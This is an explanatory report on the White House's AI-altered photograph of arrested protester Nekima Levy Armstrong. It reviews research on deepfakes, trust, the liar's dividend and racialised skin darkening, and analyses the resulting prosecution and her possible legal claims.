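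Gillian Murphy, a member of that team, also tested amateur fakes. She and her colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with public tools. PsyPost reported that the deepfakes could fool voters but may have worked no better than plain text.

The evidence on still photographs, which are closer to the altered image than video is, is also mixed. Ching and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctored photographs led people to misremember the 1989 protest in Tiananmen Square and a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome. Another experiment found that a false text with a doctored photograph was more credible than the text alone. But in two other studies, photographs were no better than written accounts at creating false memories.

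The sceptics mainly question whether the technology has a special power to persuade. The White House could have misled people with words alone, since many readers would probably have believed a caption saying that Levy Armstrong wept, like the one it gave its photograph of Virginia Basora-Gonzalez. The findings of Ching and colleagues therefore cast doubt on whether AI made the lie much more effective, but they give little reason to think that it deceived nobody. Their search also ended before the papers by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues were published.

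### Trust in official information

Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert, asked why anyone should believe an account that mixes real pictures with fake ones. Spikes told Huamani that the government "should be a place where you can trust the information", and that posts like this one were eroding that trust. He expected them to worsen existing distrust of news organisations and universities. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought officials who share AI-generated content give other people in power permission to share it unlabelled.

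EFF's *Beware* (2026) argues that governments are more likely to abuse altered pictures now that anyone can make a convincing one with a few keystrokes. It also quotes the National Press Photographers Association on the incident, which said that the integrity of photographs is essential to public trust and "to the historical record". The White House's posts go into an archive when an administration ends, and a researcher who finds the altered image there may not find Noem's photograph beside it.

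Polls show that most Americans dislike the administration's AI posts. YouGov (2025) showed 1,091 adults three of the videos from Trump's account that October. Disapproval of his posting them was 70 per cent for the video of a jet dumping sewage on protesters, 69 per cent for the fake arrest of Barack Obama and 66 per cent for the Gaza resort. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 87 per cent of respondents in a May 2026 poll for The Washington Post and ABC News reacted negatively to the picture of Trump as Jesus, as did 80 per cent of his 2024 voters.

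But a person can disapprove of a post and still believe the White House when it announces an arrest. Trump also posted all four items on his own account, and most were too absurd to deceive anyone, so they are imperfect substitutes for a realistic picture from an official account.

The video of Obama's arrest is the most similar of them to the altered image, because it realistically shows a real opponent in custody. Among Republicans, 48 per cent approved of it and 38 per cent disapproved. If they felt the same way about the picture of Levy Armstrong, any loss of trust was probably greatest among people who already distrusted the administration. That is a guess, since no pollster appears to have asked about her picture.

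YouGov also found that 73 per cent of Americans were very concerned about AI spreading misleading deepfakes. That was three months before the White House posted the altered image, so the image cannot have caused the concern.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment gives some indirect support to the fear of wider distrust. Although a general warning that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to call the genuine video of Carter a fake, their average guilt rating for that video fell from 2.18 to 1.49. News coverage of the altered image also reminded people that fakes exist, and it may have made them warier of real pictures. But the experiment measured how people judged one video, not how far they trusted a government.

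Some loss of trust would also be reasonable, because a reader who learns that an account has published a convincing fake should check its next photograph more carefully. The harm comes when people disbelieve something true, or when officials can no longer prove that it is true.

A polling company could test the claim by showing half its respondents both pictures of Levy Armstrong, then asking all of them how much they trust photographs from the White House and from other government departments. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much the image damages trust, and whether the damage spreads beyond the account that posted it.

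### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake once fakes are common. In Minnesota, an official could claim that a bystander's genuine video of an immigration agent using force was made with AI, and the many fabricated videos of such confrontations would make the claim easier to believe. A defendant could also dismiss a genuine government photograph by pointing out that the White House had published a false one.

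Officials do not appear to have tried this with Levy Armstrong's arrest. They did not call her husband's video a fake, and their replies about the altered image amounted to an admission. The concern is that the image adds to a general doubt that others can later exploit.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experiments on the idea. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they surveyed 15,287 American adults in five studies. Each participant learned about a real embarrassing or insensitive remark by one of four politicians no longer active, two from each party. Most participants read about the remark, but in two studies some watched a video of it.

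In four of the studies, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed that the story was false. The researchers invented two versions of that claim, which they call informational uncertainty and oppositional rallying. In the first, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. In the second, the politician blamed opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

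Against written stories, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the four studies, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.) In the first study, about 44 per cent of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent for one who falsely called the story misinformation. Support also rose among members of the other party.

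Schiff and colleagues tested each version of the claim against video twice, and in three of the four tests there was no significant gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, when attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That study took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong, and more of its participants had heard of deepfakes than in the first study.

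Trust in the media was no lower when a politician claimed misinformation than when the politician stayed silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than when the politician apologized, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

Schiff and colleagues found that politicians gained more support by claiming misinformation than by apologising, but not significantly more than by issuing a plain denial. They acknowledge that liars may therefore gain no more today than they did before fakes were common. If so, one more fake from the White House would do little to help a future liar. They also point out that plain denials may themselves have become more effective, which their experiments could not test.

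Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, people falsely told the video was a deepfake rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

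That gap exaggerates the benefit of claiming the video is a deepfake, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the worst interpretation of the video. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that viewers deciding the video was fake accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point effect, or about a sixth.

Their most worrying result may be that people who read an apology from one of the two politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas, were unsure that the video of him was real, even though he had apparently admitted that it was. They gave the genuine video an average of 4.09 on a scale where 4 means "undecided" and 7 means "technically manipulated".

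Clark and Lewandowsky also falsely warned some people that a genuine video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiment, these viewers were more inclined to think the video was fake, and they rated guilt at 1.29 on average, compared with 2.18 among viewers who got no warning. Clark and Lewandowsky see this as support for the liar's dividend. But in the experiment with the influencer, the false warning had no significant effect on either belief.

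People do dismiss genuine footage outside the laboratory. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, in which the most common misinformation about deepfakes was the claim that real material was fake. The study does not show how many people believed these claims.

These experiments studied a general tendency. None used still photographs or tested whether a government's earlier fake makes later denials more convincing. An earlier fake could make the government's own denials less convincing, because an official who has published a fake is less credible when accusing others of doing so. The administration's opponents may be the most likely to gain from the altered image, since they can now cite it to cast doubt on official photographs they find inconvenient.

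### Humiliation and racist caricature

Levy Armstrong learned about the image in jail, when her husband told her by phone, and first saw it after her release the next day. "I thought the image was grotesque," she said in IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*. She said it exaggerated her features, made her look "hysterical", and degraded her by reducing her to "some scared crying woman". In her view, the government invented a picture in which she looked weak because arresting her had failed to break her. She added that the White House had "acted like a $2 tabloid".

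This is the only one of the five harms with direct evidence about the altered image. Levy Armstrong is the best witness to whether the image humiliated her. Revealing that it was altered may not have undone the harm, since Ching and colleagues note that fake pornography can damage a person's reputation even when viewers know it is fake.

She also compared the image to racist propaganda from the Jim Crow era, when American states enforced racial segregation by law. EFF placed it in a longer tradition that includes Nazi cartoons of Jews and American cartoons of Japanese people during the Second World War. EFF's closest example was a 1994 *Time* magazine cover that used an artificially darkened photograph of O.J. Simpson, the former football star then accused of murder. Like Levy Armstrong, Simpson was a Black defendant who had not yet been tried.

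The comparison with the *Time* cover depends on the White House's image being darker, which several observers saw but nobody has measured. The comparison with caricature also covers the contorted face. Whether viewers see racism in that face depends partly on what they know about earlier images, so a historian's judgement is more useful here than an experiment.

Experiments can test a narrower question, which is whether a darker picture of a Black person makes viewers think of racist stereotypes. Messing, Plaut and Jabon (2017), in *Bias in the Flesh*, studied it with pictures of Barack Obama. They collected 126 advertisements from the 2008 presidential campaign, which contained 534 still images of Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, and outlined the candidate's face in each. They then calculated the brightness of every pixel in the face:

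V = max(R, G, B)

Here R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue values, and V is 0 for black and 1 for white. The average V across the face measures how dark the person looks.

Among McCain's advertisements that linked Obama to crime, 86 per cent contained at least one picture from the darkest quarter of the images of him, compared with 30 per cent of other advertisements. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged all the images of Obama in each advertisement. Obama's own campaign also used darker pictures of him, on average, than McCain's did.

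In a second study, they showed people online either a lightened or a darkened photograph of Obama and asked them to complete 11 words with missing letters. Three of the words could become "lazy", "dirty" or "poor". The researchers first reported that people who saw the darker picture produced clearly more of these, averaging 0.45 compared with 0.33. They later found mistakes in their analysis, and the corrected averages are 0.41 and 0.34. If skin tone had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. With a broader set of words, the difference almost disappeared.

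A later post on Messing's website, *Replication of 'Bias in the Flesh'*, describes a repeat of the experiment. Darker pictures again brought stereotypes to mind, but less strongly than the original article had suggested.

Obama was also so famous that viewers already knew a lot about him. *Do explicit racial cues influence candidate preference?* compared two stages of the same campaign and concluded that subtle changes in skin tone can affect opinions while voters are still learning about a candidate. Most people who saw the White House's post probably knew little or nothing about Levy Armstrong. If the image did darken her skin, it may have affected their opinion of her more than the later experiments with Obama suggest.

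None of this research shows why someone darkened a picture. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, the researchers offered several explanations for the dark pictures of Obama. The campaign may have darkened whole advertisements to make them look sinister, or chosen existing photographs that were darker. Its staff may also have unconsciously associated dark skin with crime. These alternatives also count against EFF's claim that only racial prejudice could explain darker skin in the White House's image. The researchers added that such pictures can do harm whether or not anybody intended it.

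Messing and colleagues also cite a study in which Black defendants with more stereotypically Black features, including darker skin, were more likely to receive a death sentence. That study compared real faces, not edited pictures, and Levy Armstrong's charges do not carry the death penalty. The finding is still a reason to take the racial objection seriously when the person pictured is awaiting trial.

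### Deterring protest

Levy Armstrong told IBTimes UK that the image reminded her of how slaveholders disfigured the bodies of enslaved people to frighten others and prevent uprisings. Her comparison implies that the image was also aimed at deterring people who might otherwise join the next protest. Lawyers call such deterrence a chilling effect, meaning that fear of punishment stops people from exercising a right.

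The argument is plausible. Someone deciding whether to protest already has to consider the risk of arrest. After 22 January, they also had to consider that the White House might show millions of people a false picture of them in distress, and that they could do little to stop it. A correction would not remove this fear and might increase it, because the threat is greatest for people who know the picture was false.

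No study appears to have measured whether the image deterred anyone, and measuring this would be difficult. The image appeared on the day of the arrests and in the same month as Renee Good's death. Huamani reported that by 27 January federal officers had also killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Fear of prison or of being shot would be a more likely reason for any drop in protests than fear of an edited photograph, and anger at the killings could increase protests enough to hide any effect the image had.

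Levy Armstrong and her husband were not deterred from speaking out. Her husband, Marques Armstrong, spoke to supporters at the St. Paul courthouse on the day of the arrest and promised them video that would "dispel the lies", according to the Daily Herald. She criticised the White House publicly as soon as she was free. But she is a civil rights lawyer who has led protests for more than a decade, and a chilling effect would be more likely among people with less experience and no lawyer. Researchers could test for one by showing the two pictures to some survey respondents and neither to the rest, then asking everyone how willing they would be to attend a protest where they might be arrested.

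## The altered image in the criminal case

The government that posted the altered image was also prosecuting Levy Armstrong. Her lawyers could argue in court that the image had prejudiced potential jurors against her, or that it was evidence the government had charged her to punish her for her views. Both arguments are hard to win under US law.

### Prejudicial publicity

The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to an impartial jury. People who have heard about the case can still serve as jurors if they can set that aside and decide on the evidence in court. A defendant who objects to publicity usually has to show that it biased the jurors, since courts presume bias only in extreme cases.

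The Supreme Court presumed prejudice from pretrial publicity in *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), after a local television station had three times broadcast a film of a murder suspect confessing to the sheriff, in a parish of about 150,000 people. The court declined to presume prejudice in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), although Houston newspapers had been very hostile in covering the collapse of the energy company Enron and its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. The justices considered the size of the community, the content of the coverage, the time that had passed before the trial, and whether the verdict suggested bias, given that the jury had acquitted Skilling on some counts.

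By these standards, the altered image is a poor basis for presuming bias. Minnesota has more than five million people, and any trial would start at least about a year after the White House's post. A picture of a woman crying is also much less damaging than a filmed confession, though some viewers might take her tears for remorse. The caption may be more prejudicial than the tears, because it stated as fact that she had orchestrated "church riots".

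Even if the image influenced some potential jurors, a judge would normally try milder remedies before dismissing a case. The judge can ask potential jurors what they have seen, exclude those who cannot be fair, or postpone or move the trial.

Separate rules limit what people involved in a criminal case can say about it publicly outside court. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, prohibit lawyers in a case from making public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. Prosecutors must also avoid comments likely to increase public condemnation of the accused, and take reasonable care to stop investigators working with them from making such comments. Under a Justice Department regulation, the department's staff should not release photographs of a defendant unless doing so serves a law enforcement purpose.

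These rules apply more clearly to Pam Bondi, then attorney general, than to the White House communications staff, who were neither lawyers in the case nor Justice Department employees. To use the rules against the altered image, the defence would probably have to show that prosecutors had some part in it, and no evidence of that has emerged. The defence would have a stronger argument about the original photo, because Homeland Security agents were investigating the protest for the prosecutors. But a breach normally leads to professional discipline or an order to stop commenting publicly, and very rarely to dismissal of the charges.

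### The test for vindictive prosecution

Vindictive prosecution means charging someone to punish them for exercising a legal right, which violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. In the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota's federal courts, a defendant must present "objective evidence" that the prosecutor intended the charges as punishment. In some circumstances a court will presume vindictiveness, and the government must then give a legitimate explanation.

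Most successful claims of vindictive prosecution involve prosecutors who add charges after a defendant exercises a right, such as the right to appeal. Prosecutors asked for both charges against Levy Armstrong, conspiracy and a FACE Act violation, on 20 January, three days before she publicly criticised the White House over the image, so neither charge was a response to her criticism. The magistrate judge approved only the conspiracy charge, but by the end of the month a grand jury had indicted her on both.

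Defendants often also claim selective prosecution, meaning that the government charged them for an improper reason, such as their politics, while ignoring other people who did the same thing. Donald Trump made both claims as a defendant. In *Order and opinion denying Trump motion to dismiss the indictment* (2024), Judge Tanya Chutkan rejected them and called the standard for selective prosecution "particularly demanding". A defendant needs "clear evidence" to overcome the presumption that a prosecutor acted lawfully.

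Trump's Justice Department now relies on the same high standard. When the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, asked a court in Alabama to dismiss charges against it, prosecutors replied in *United States' Response and Objection to the Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* that such claims face "a heavy burden" and succeed "only in the narrowest of circumstances".

A defendant who cannot yet prove vindictiveness may still obtain discovery, meaning access to the government's internal records, by presenting specific facts that raise "a significant doubt" about the motive for the charges. The altered image is more likely to help Levy Armstrong meet this lower standard than win a dismissal. The records could show whether the White House discussed the image with prosecutors.

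Officials' public statements have already helped one defendant, Kilmar Abrego Garcia. Trump had displayed a photo of his hand with "MS-13" printed above the fingers. Abrego Garcia argued that the government charged him because he sued over his deportation. The judge first found grounds to presume vindictiveness, largely because of senior officials' public comments. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* said "That is the situation here" after quoting an old warning about prosecutors who pick the person first and the crime second.

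The decision does not bind judges in Minnesota. Abrego Garcia's claim also rested on a clear sequence of events, in which he sued the government and won orders requiring it to facilitate his return. Levy Armstrong had criticised immigration enforcement for weeks, but the government charged her only after she took part in disrupting a church service, which gives prosecutors an obvious alternative explanation for the charges.

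### What lawyers predicted in January

In January, journalists asked several lawyers how the image would affect the case. They included Jeffrey Lichtman, a New York criminal defence lawyer, Ron Kuby, the civil rights lawyer who had called the case a "simple disorderly conduct case", and the experts The Guardian interviewed. Most doubted that the image would end the prosecution. In *Experts*, written for the Minnesota Reformer, Martucci reported that legal experts thought the post might have damaged the government's case against at least one of the protesters.

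These opinions are compatible, because a case can weaken without failing. A juror who learned that the White House had published a false picture of the defendant might trust the government's evidence less. But jurors might never hear about the image. Judges, not juries, decide claims of vindictive prosecution, and a judge could exclude the image because it is not evidence of what happened in the church.

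### The February filing

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, cited the image in court on 2 February, 11 days after the White House posted it. His filing asked the judge to lift restrictions on her release, not to dismiss the case. One restriction required her to get permission before travelling outside Minnesota. Another barred guns from her home, which Kushner said deprived her husband of his right to have one.

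Kushner mainly argued that the court had released her co-defendants on 30 January without similar restrictions. He wrote that there was "no rational basis" for treating her differently, since she had lived in Minnesota for 23 years and had a family and two businesses there. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* quotes Kushner's statement that the White House had altered the photo "to make it falsely appear that she was crying and making her face darker". He called this part of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith".

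He also accused the Justice Department of using her mugshot as a "trophy". According to The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*, he added that Bondi had recently posted the names and mugshots of 16 other protesters.

The New Republic reported that Kushner claimed such events had already influenced the court's treatment of the co-defendants, but the filing said only that "it is possible" they had. Both outlets wrote about the filing before the court ruled, so neither reported whether the argument worked. Even a favourable ruling might have revealed little about the image's influence, because the comparison with her co-defendants was reason enough to relax the conditions.

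### The indictments

By the time Kushner filed his request, a grand jury had indicted Levy Armstrong and others, including Don Lemon and Georgia Fort, journalists who had covered the protest. After the magistrate judge refused to approve charges against Lemon, prosecutors had asked the district's chief judge for an urgent review and then the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals to intervene. When that failed, they went to the grand jury.

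A superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, later raised the number of defendants to 39. Prosecutors had misidentified one of them. That person had no involvement in the protest, according to *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (2026), and the court dismissed the charges against them "with prejudice", so the government cannot bring them again. That left 38 defendants, but in November Combs (2026) still called the group the "Righteous 39" in *Cities Church defendants say FACE Act charges are political*.

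The two charges together carry a maximum of 20 years in prison. On its page about the case, the Justice Department describes the protest as a "coordinated takeover-style attack" by about 40 "agitators", including all the defendants. The White House also called Levy Armstrong an "agitator" in its caption. The shared word is weak evidence of a common political motive, since officials throughout the administration use it for protesters.

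Prosecutors wanted the court to treat the case as complex, which would allow more time before trial than the Speedy Trial Act normally permits. The defendants objected. Prosecutors also warned that "the number of defendants could increase", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-ICE church protesters insist case is not spreading conspiracy*.

### Whether the indictment describes a crime

KFGO's *Protesters involved in St. Paul church demonstration file motion to drop charges* (2026) reported in June that lawyers for 33 defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case. In their *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*, they argue that the indictment does not describe a federal crime even if every fact in it is true. This may be the defence's most important argument, and it is unrelated to the image.

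The argument depends on the FACE Act's definitions. "Intimidate" means to make people reasonably fear bodily harm, and "interfere with" means to restrict their freedom of movement. "Physical obstruction" means making it impossible, or unreasonably difficult or hazardous, to enter or leave a place of worship. The defence lawyers say the 19-page indictment lists 41 acts, none of which meets these definitions. In their view, prosecutors have treated disrupting a church service as a federal crime when Congress did not make it one.

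The lawyers overstate what the law requires when they say in their introduction that protesters must have "fully blocked" the way in or out. Under the definition they quote later, making passage unreasonably difficult is enough. Worshippers' accounts of crowded aisles and blocked stairs could fit that definition, although the law refers to getting in and out of the building and some of the complaints are about movement inside it.

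In New Jersey, Judge Katharine Hayden recently dismissed a civil lawsuit that the government had brought under the same law against pro-Palestinian protesters. She found that the complaint did not adequately describe violations of the law and gave the government 30 days to try again (Singh, *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*, 2 October 2026). The ruling is not binding in Minnesota, but it shows that a court may demand more than an allegation that a protest frightened or disturbed people.

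### The White House's post about Don Lemon

Federal agents arrested Lemon at a Los Angeles hotel around midnight on the night of 29 January. At 9:50 the next morning, the White House account posted his picture with the words "When life gives you lemons". He first appeared before a judge that afternoon. The White House had also posted the altered image of Levy Armstrong on the morning of her arrest, before her first court appearance.

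Lemon's lawyers, Joseph Thompson, Abbe Lowell and colleagues, cite the post in *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, filed on 7 August 2026. They object to the mockery but do not accuse the White House of altering the picture. They say the post celebrated a "humiliation ritual" and list it among official statements "showing that punishment is the goal". They also note that Lemon had offered to turn himself in. Levy Armstrong's lawyer made the same offer before her arrest. In April 2026 the Justice Department criticised the Biden administration for arresting anti-abortion protesters instead of letting them surrender.

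A joke about an arrest shows that someone at the White House enjoyed it, but it does not explain why prosecutors brought the charges. Lemon's lawyers therefore combine it with statements by people who had more influence over the case:

- **Trump** called Lemon a "loser" and a "lightweight" on 20 January, the day the government asked for a warrant to arrest him. He had been insulting Lemon publicly for years.
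- **Bondi** said the government would pursue people who took part even if they were a "failed CNN journalist".
- **Harmeet Dhillon**, then head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, accused Lemon of "pseudo journalism" and promised to pursue the case "to the ends of the earth".

The lawyers also try to show that the White House started the prosecution. On the evening of the protest, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, posted that Trump would not tolerate the harassment of Christians in places of worship. Dhillon replied "ON IT!" six minutes later. With that reply, a senior prosecutor publicly presented herself as acting on the president's wishes. But Dhillon had warned Lemon that he was "on notice" about two hours before Leavitt's post, so she was probably already interested in the case.

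Lemon's lawyers concede that few defendants in the Eighth Circuit have defeated an initial set of charges by proving vindictiveness, but they argue that this case is unprecedented and that the government has lost the usual presumption that it acts properly. In June, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz cancelled six grand jury subpoenas to Minnesota officials after finding that the government had issued them "to harass, coerce, and retaliate". His finding in that related investigation is better evidence of vindictiveness than any social media post. One federal prosecutor, Flavio de Abreu, worked on both that investigation and the church case until the government withdrew him from both in July.

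Fort's lawyers say that Timothy Gerber, the lead agent, swore in at least 15 search warrant applications that Fort had chanted with the protesters, and that prosecutors later admitted this was false. Gerber also wrote the affidavit supporting Levy Armstrong's arrest. An error about Fort is a reason to check his account of Levy Armstrong against the recordings, though it does not prove that account wrong.

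### How far the same argument helps Levy Armstrong

The altered image is better evidence of a wish to humiliate than the post about Lemon is. The White House invented Levy Armstrong's distress, and Kaelan Dorr treated the arrest and the mockery as parts of one campaign when he promised that both law enforcement and the memes would continue. The caption also refers to a "far-left agitator," which suggests that her politics mattered to whoever wrote it.

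To prove vindictive prosecution, though, she would have to connect that hostility to the decision to charge her. The image is weak evidence of this because prosecutors had asked for the arrest warrant two days earlier, and nobody has shown that the person who altered the photo had any influence over them. Vice President Vance's promise to send the protesters to prison may be more useful to her, since he made it before her arrest and it directly concerned punishment.

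Her claim is also weaker than Lemon's. The magistrate judge found probable cause for the conspiracy charge against her but for neither charge against Lemon, and Lemon can say that he was reporting on the protest, which Levy Armstrong helped lead. The First Amendment protects her criticism of ICE, but it would not protect her if a jury found that she had conspired to intimidate worshippers.

A broader motion on behalf of the defendants appears to cover Levy Armstrong. MPR News' *Cities Church defendants file dozens of motions challenging charges* (2026) reported on 1 September that lawyers were seeking dismissal for all 38 defendants and arguing that the administration had unfairly targeted them. In November, MPR News described a motion claiming that the defendants' prosecution under the FACE Act was selective or vindictive. Neither report says that the motion relies on the altered image.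 The November report mentions the image only when introducing Levy Armstrong, who called the charges "a clear targeted attack".

### The government's answer and the November hearings

The government had not answered Lemon's motion when the Washington Examiner's *Don Lemon moves to dismiss case over Minnesota church protest* covered it in August. MPR News later reported that prosecutors had accused the defendants of trying to "micromanage the government's prosecution". That wording suggests the usual defence of prosecutorial discretion, the principle that prosecutors, rather than defendants or judges, decide whom to charge. No report of the case quotes a government filing that explains why the White House published a false picture of a defendant.

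The court scheduled four hearings in November to consider more than 60 motions. At the first, on 3 November, defendants and their supporters filled the St. Paul courthouse. The last two were due on 9 and 10 November. Defence lawyers argued that the charges were political, and prosecutors disagreed, Combs reported.

On 10 November, Levy Armstrong's lawyers added a filing about the threat she allegedly made in the church. They said the indictment misquoted the pastor's grand jury testimony and took the remark out of context. But according to Burris, they accepted that whether she made the remark is a factual question. Judges generally leave such questions to a jury, so the filing may do more to help her at trial than to prevent one.

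### The position in December 2026

All 38 defendants have pleaded not guilty. As of early December, the court does not appear to have announced a ruling on the motions to dismiss or a trial date. The initials on the court filings indicate that Laura Provinzino and Douglas Micko, the judges who dealt with Levy Armstrong's release in January, are also handling the criminal case.

The lawyers who doubted that the image would end the prosecution have been right so far. More than ten months later, Levy Armstrong still faces two felony charges.

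It is too early to tell whether the image will damage the government's case, as predicted. Kushner cited the image as evidence of bad faith within two weeks, but no judge is known to have relied on it, and no jury has heard the case. If a judge orders discovery into the government's motives, that would be the clearest sign that official statements had hurt the prosecution. If the court instead dismisses the charges because the indictment does not describe a crime, the image will have played no part in the dismissal.

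## What the law allows a government to publish about a person

Outside the criminal case, Levy Armstrong could try to sue the government or the people responsible for the altered image. She does not appear to have filed or announced such a suit. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called the image "outrageous defamation" in comments The Journal published, so libel is the natural claim to consider first.

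### Defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to other people, that harms someone's reputation. Libel is defamation in writing or pictures. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, went through the requirements and told Gizmodo, "It's not clear to me that even if she [Levy Armstrong] sues, she wins."

Levy Armstrong would first have to show that the image was a statement of fact. People normally take a photograph as a record of what happened, but Goldman expected the government to argue that the image was a parody or too obviously false to fool anyone. He called that argument "sophistry" but thought it could succeed.

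In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court considered the case of a journalist accused of changing a psychoanalyst's words inside quotation marks. It held that a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. If a court applied the same test to photographs, altering one to show a composed woman sobbing would probably meet it, though brightening one rarely would.

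Harm to reputation is harder to prove. Goldman pointed out that people expect someone under arrest to cry, so viewers might not think less of Levy Armstrong. She could reply that her standing as a protest leader depends partly on her composure, but courts usually ask how the wider community would see her.

The caption's claim that she orchestrated riots could do more damage, since falsely accusing someone of a crime is a classic form of defamation. But it is harder to prove false, because she helped organise the protest and a court might treat the wording as exaggeration or opinion.

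Levy Armstrong would also have to prove more than a private citizen would. She has led a chapter of a national organisation and run for mayor, so a court would probably treat her as a public figure, at least on policing and protest. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court's definition does not require an intent to harm, although Goldman described actual malice as including one.

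Whoever altered the photo knew the tears were false. But the defendant might be someone else, such as the person who approved the post, and Levy Armstrong would need evidence of what that person knew.

Some states recognise a separate claim called false light, for publicity that misrepresents someone in a highly offensive way, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. It would suit this image better than libel, but the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected false light in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), partly because it feared the effect on free speech.

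She also has limited time to sue. Minnesota allows two years for a libel suit, but the District of Columbia, where the White House staff work, allows only one year, which would end on 22 January 2027.

### The government's immunity

A libel suit would probably fail before a judge reached any of these questions. People can sue the United States for damages only when Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many wrongs that federal employees commit at work. One exception, section 2680(h) of Title 28, excludes any claim "arising out of" libel, slander, misrepresentation or deceit, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law.

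The same provision restores some claims against law enforcement officers, including those for assault, false arrest and malicious prosecution, but not libel. Other people caught up in the Minnesota immigration operation have therefore had an easier way to bring claims. Ten of them filed claims alleging that agents used excessive force and violated their right to protest, according to a news report on ArcaMax. Renée Good's relatives have sued the United States, the officer who shot her and other officials, as reported in Law360's *Family Of Renée Good Sues Feds Over Fatal ICE Shooting*.

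Levy Armstrong could try to avoid the exception by calling her claim something else, such as intentional infliction of emotional distress, which is not on the list of excluded claims. But judges look at the substance of a complaint, and distress caused by a false picture the government published is very close to libel.

The same exception would probably bar a suit against an individual official. If Levy Armstrong sued Kaelan Dorr, who defended the post, the Justice Department could certify that he had acted within the scope of his job. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the United States would then replace him as the defendant, and the court would have to dismiss the claim because the United States is immune from libel suits. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court confirmed that the employee stays protected even when this leaves the injured person with no one to sue.

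Levy Armstrong could challenge the certification, but courts define the scope of an official's job broadly. Kentucky high-school students sued Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Deb Haaland for defamation over tweets about the students. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that commenting on public events was part of the politicians' jobs and that immunity barred the suit. Posting on the official White House account is even more clearly part of a communications employee's job.

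The protection has limits. In 2023 the Justice Department stopped arguing that Donald Trump had acted within his job as president in 2019, when he denied the writer E. Jean Carroll's accusation of sexual assault and attacked her motives. A jury later awarded Carroll $83.3 million. But that dispute was about Trump's private conduct before he took office, while the altered image was about a federal arrest.

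The Westfall Act also protects only government employees, so whether Levy Armstrong can sue anyone for libel may depend on who edited the photo. If a contractor or supporter made the image and gave it to the White House, she might be able to sue that person, although a contractor could claim some immunity for work the government had ordered.

### Constitutional claims

The Westfall Act does not block claims that an official violated the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty without due process, and a false official picture might seem to take away her reputation without any process.

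*Paul v. Davis* (1976) makes it very difficult to argue that the government violates a person's right to due process by defaming them. Police chiefs in the Louisville area sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer with names and photographs of "active shoplifters". It included Edward Davis because he had been arrested for shoplifting, though no court had convicted him. A judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. The Supreme Court assumed the flyer had defamed Davis and still ruled against him. It held that damage to reputation alone does not deprive a person of liberty or property.

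Lower courts call the resulting rule "stigma plus". A person must show that the government damaged their reputation and also took away a legal right or status, such as a job. Levy Armstrong lost some freedom when she was jailed and when the court restricted her travel, but those losses came from the criminal charge. She would need evidence that the image itself caused a similar loss.

A different argument rests on *Lauro v. Charles* (2000), a New York case. A detective had put a handcuffed suspect in a car, driven him around the block and led him back into the police station so that a television crew could film it. A federal appeals court held that staging the scene violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, because it humiliated the suspect without serving any law enforcement purpose. The altered image invented a humiliating scene too, but the detective physically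 moved a suspect in custody, while someone at the White House could have altered a photograph without going near Levy Armstrong. The ruling also does not bind courts in Minnesota.

Retaliation is probably Levy Armstrong's best constitutional claim. She would have to show that her speech was protected, that officials responded with something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that they did so because of her speech. Her criticism of ICE was protected, and the caption is some evidence that it motivated the officials.

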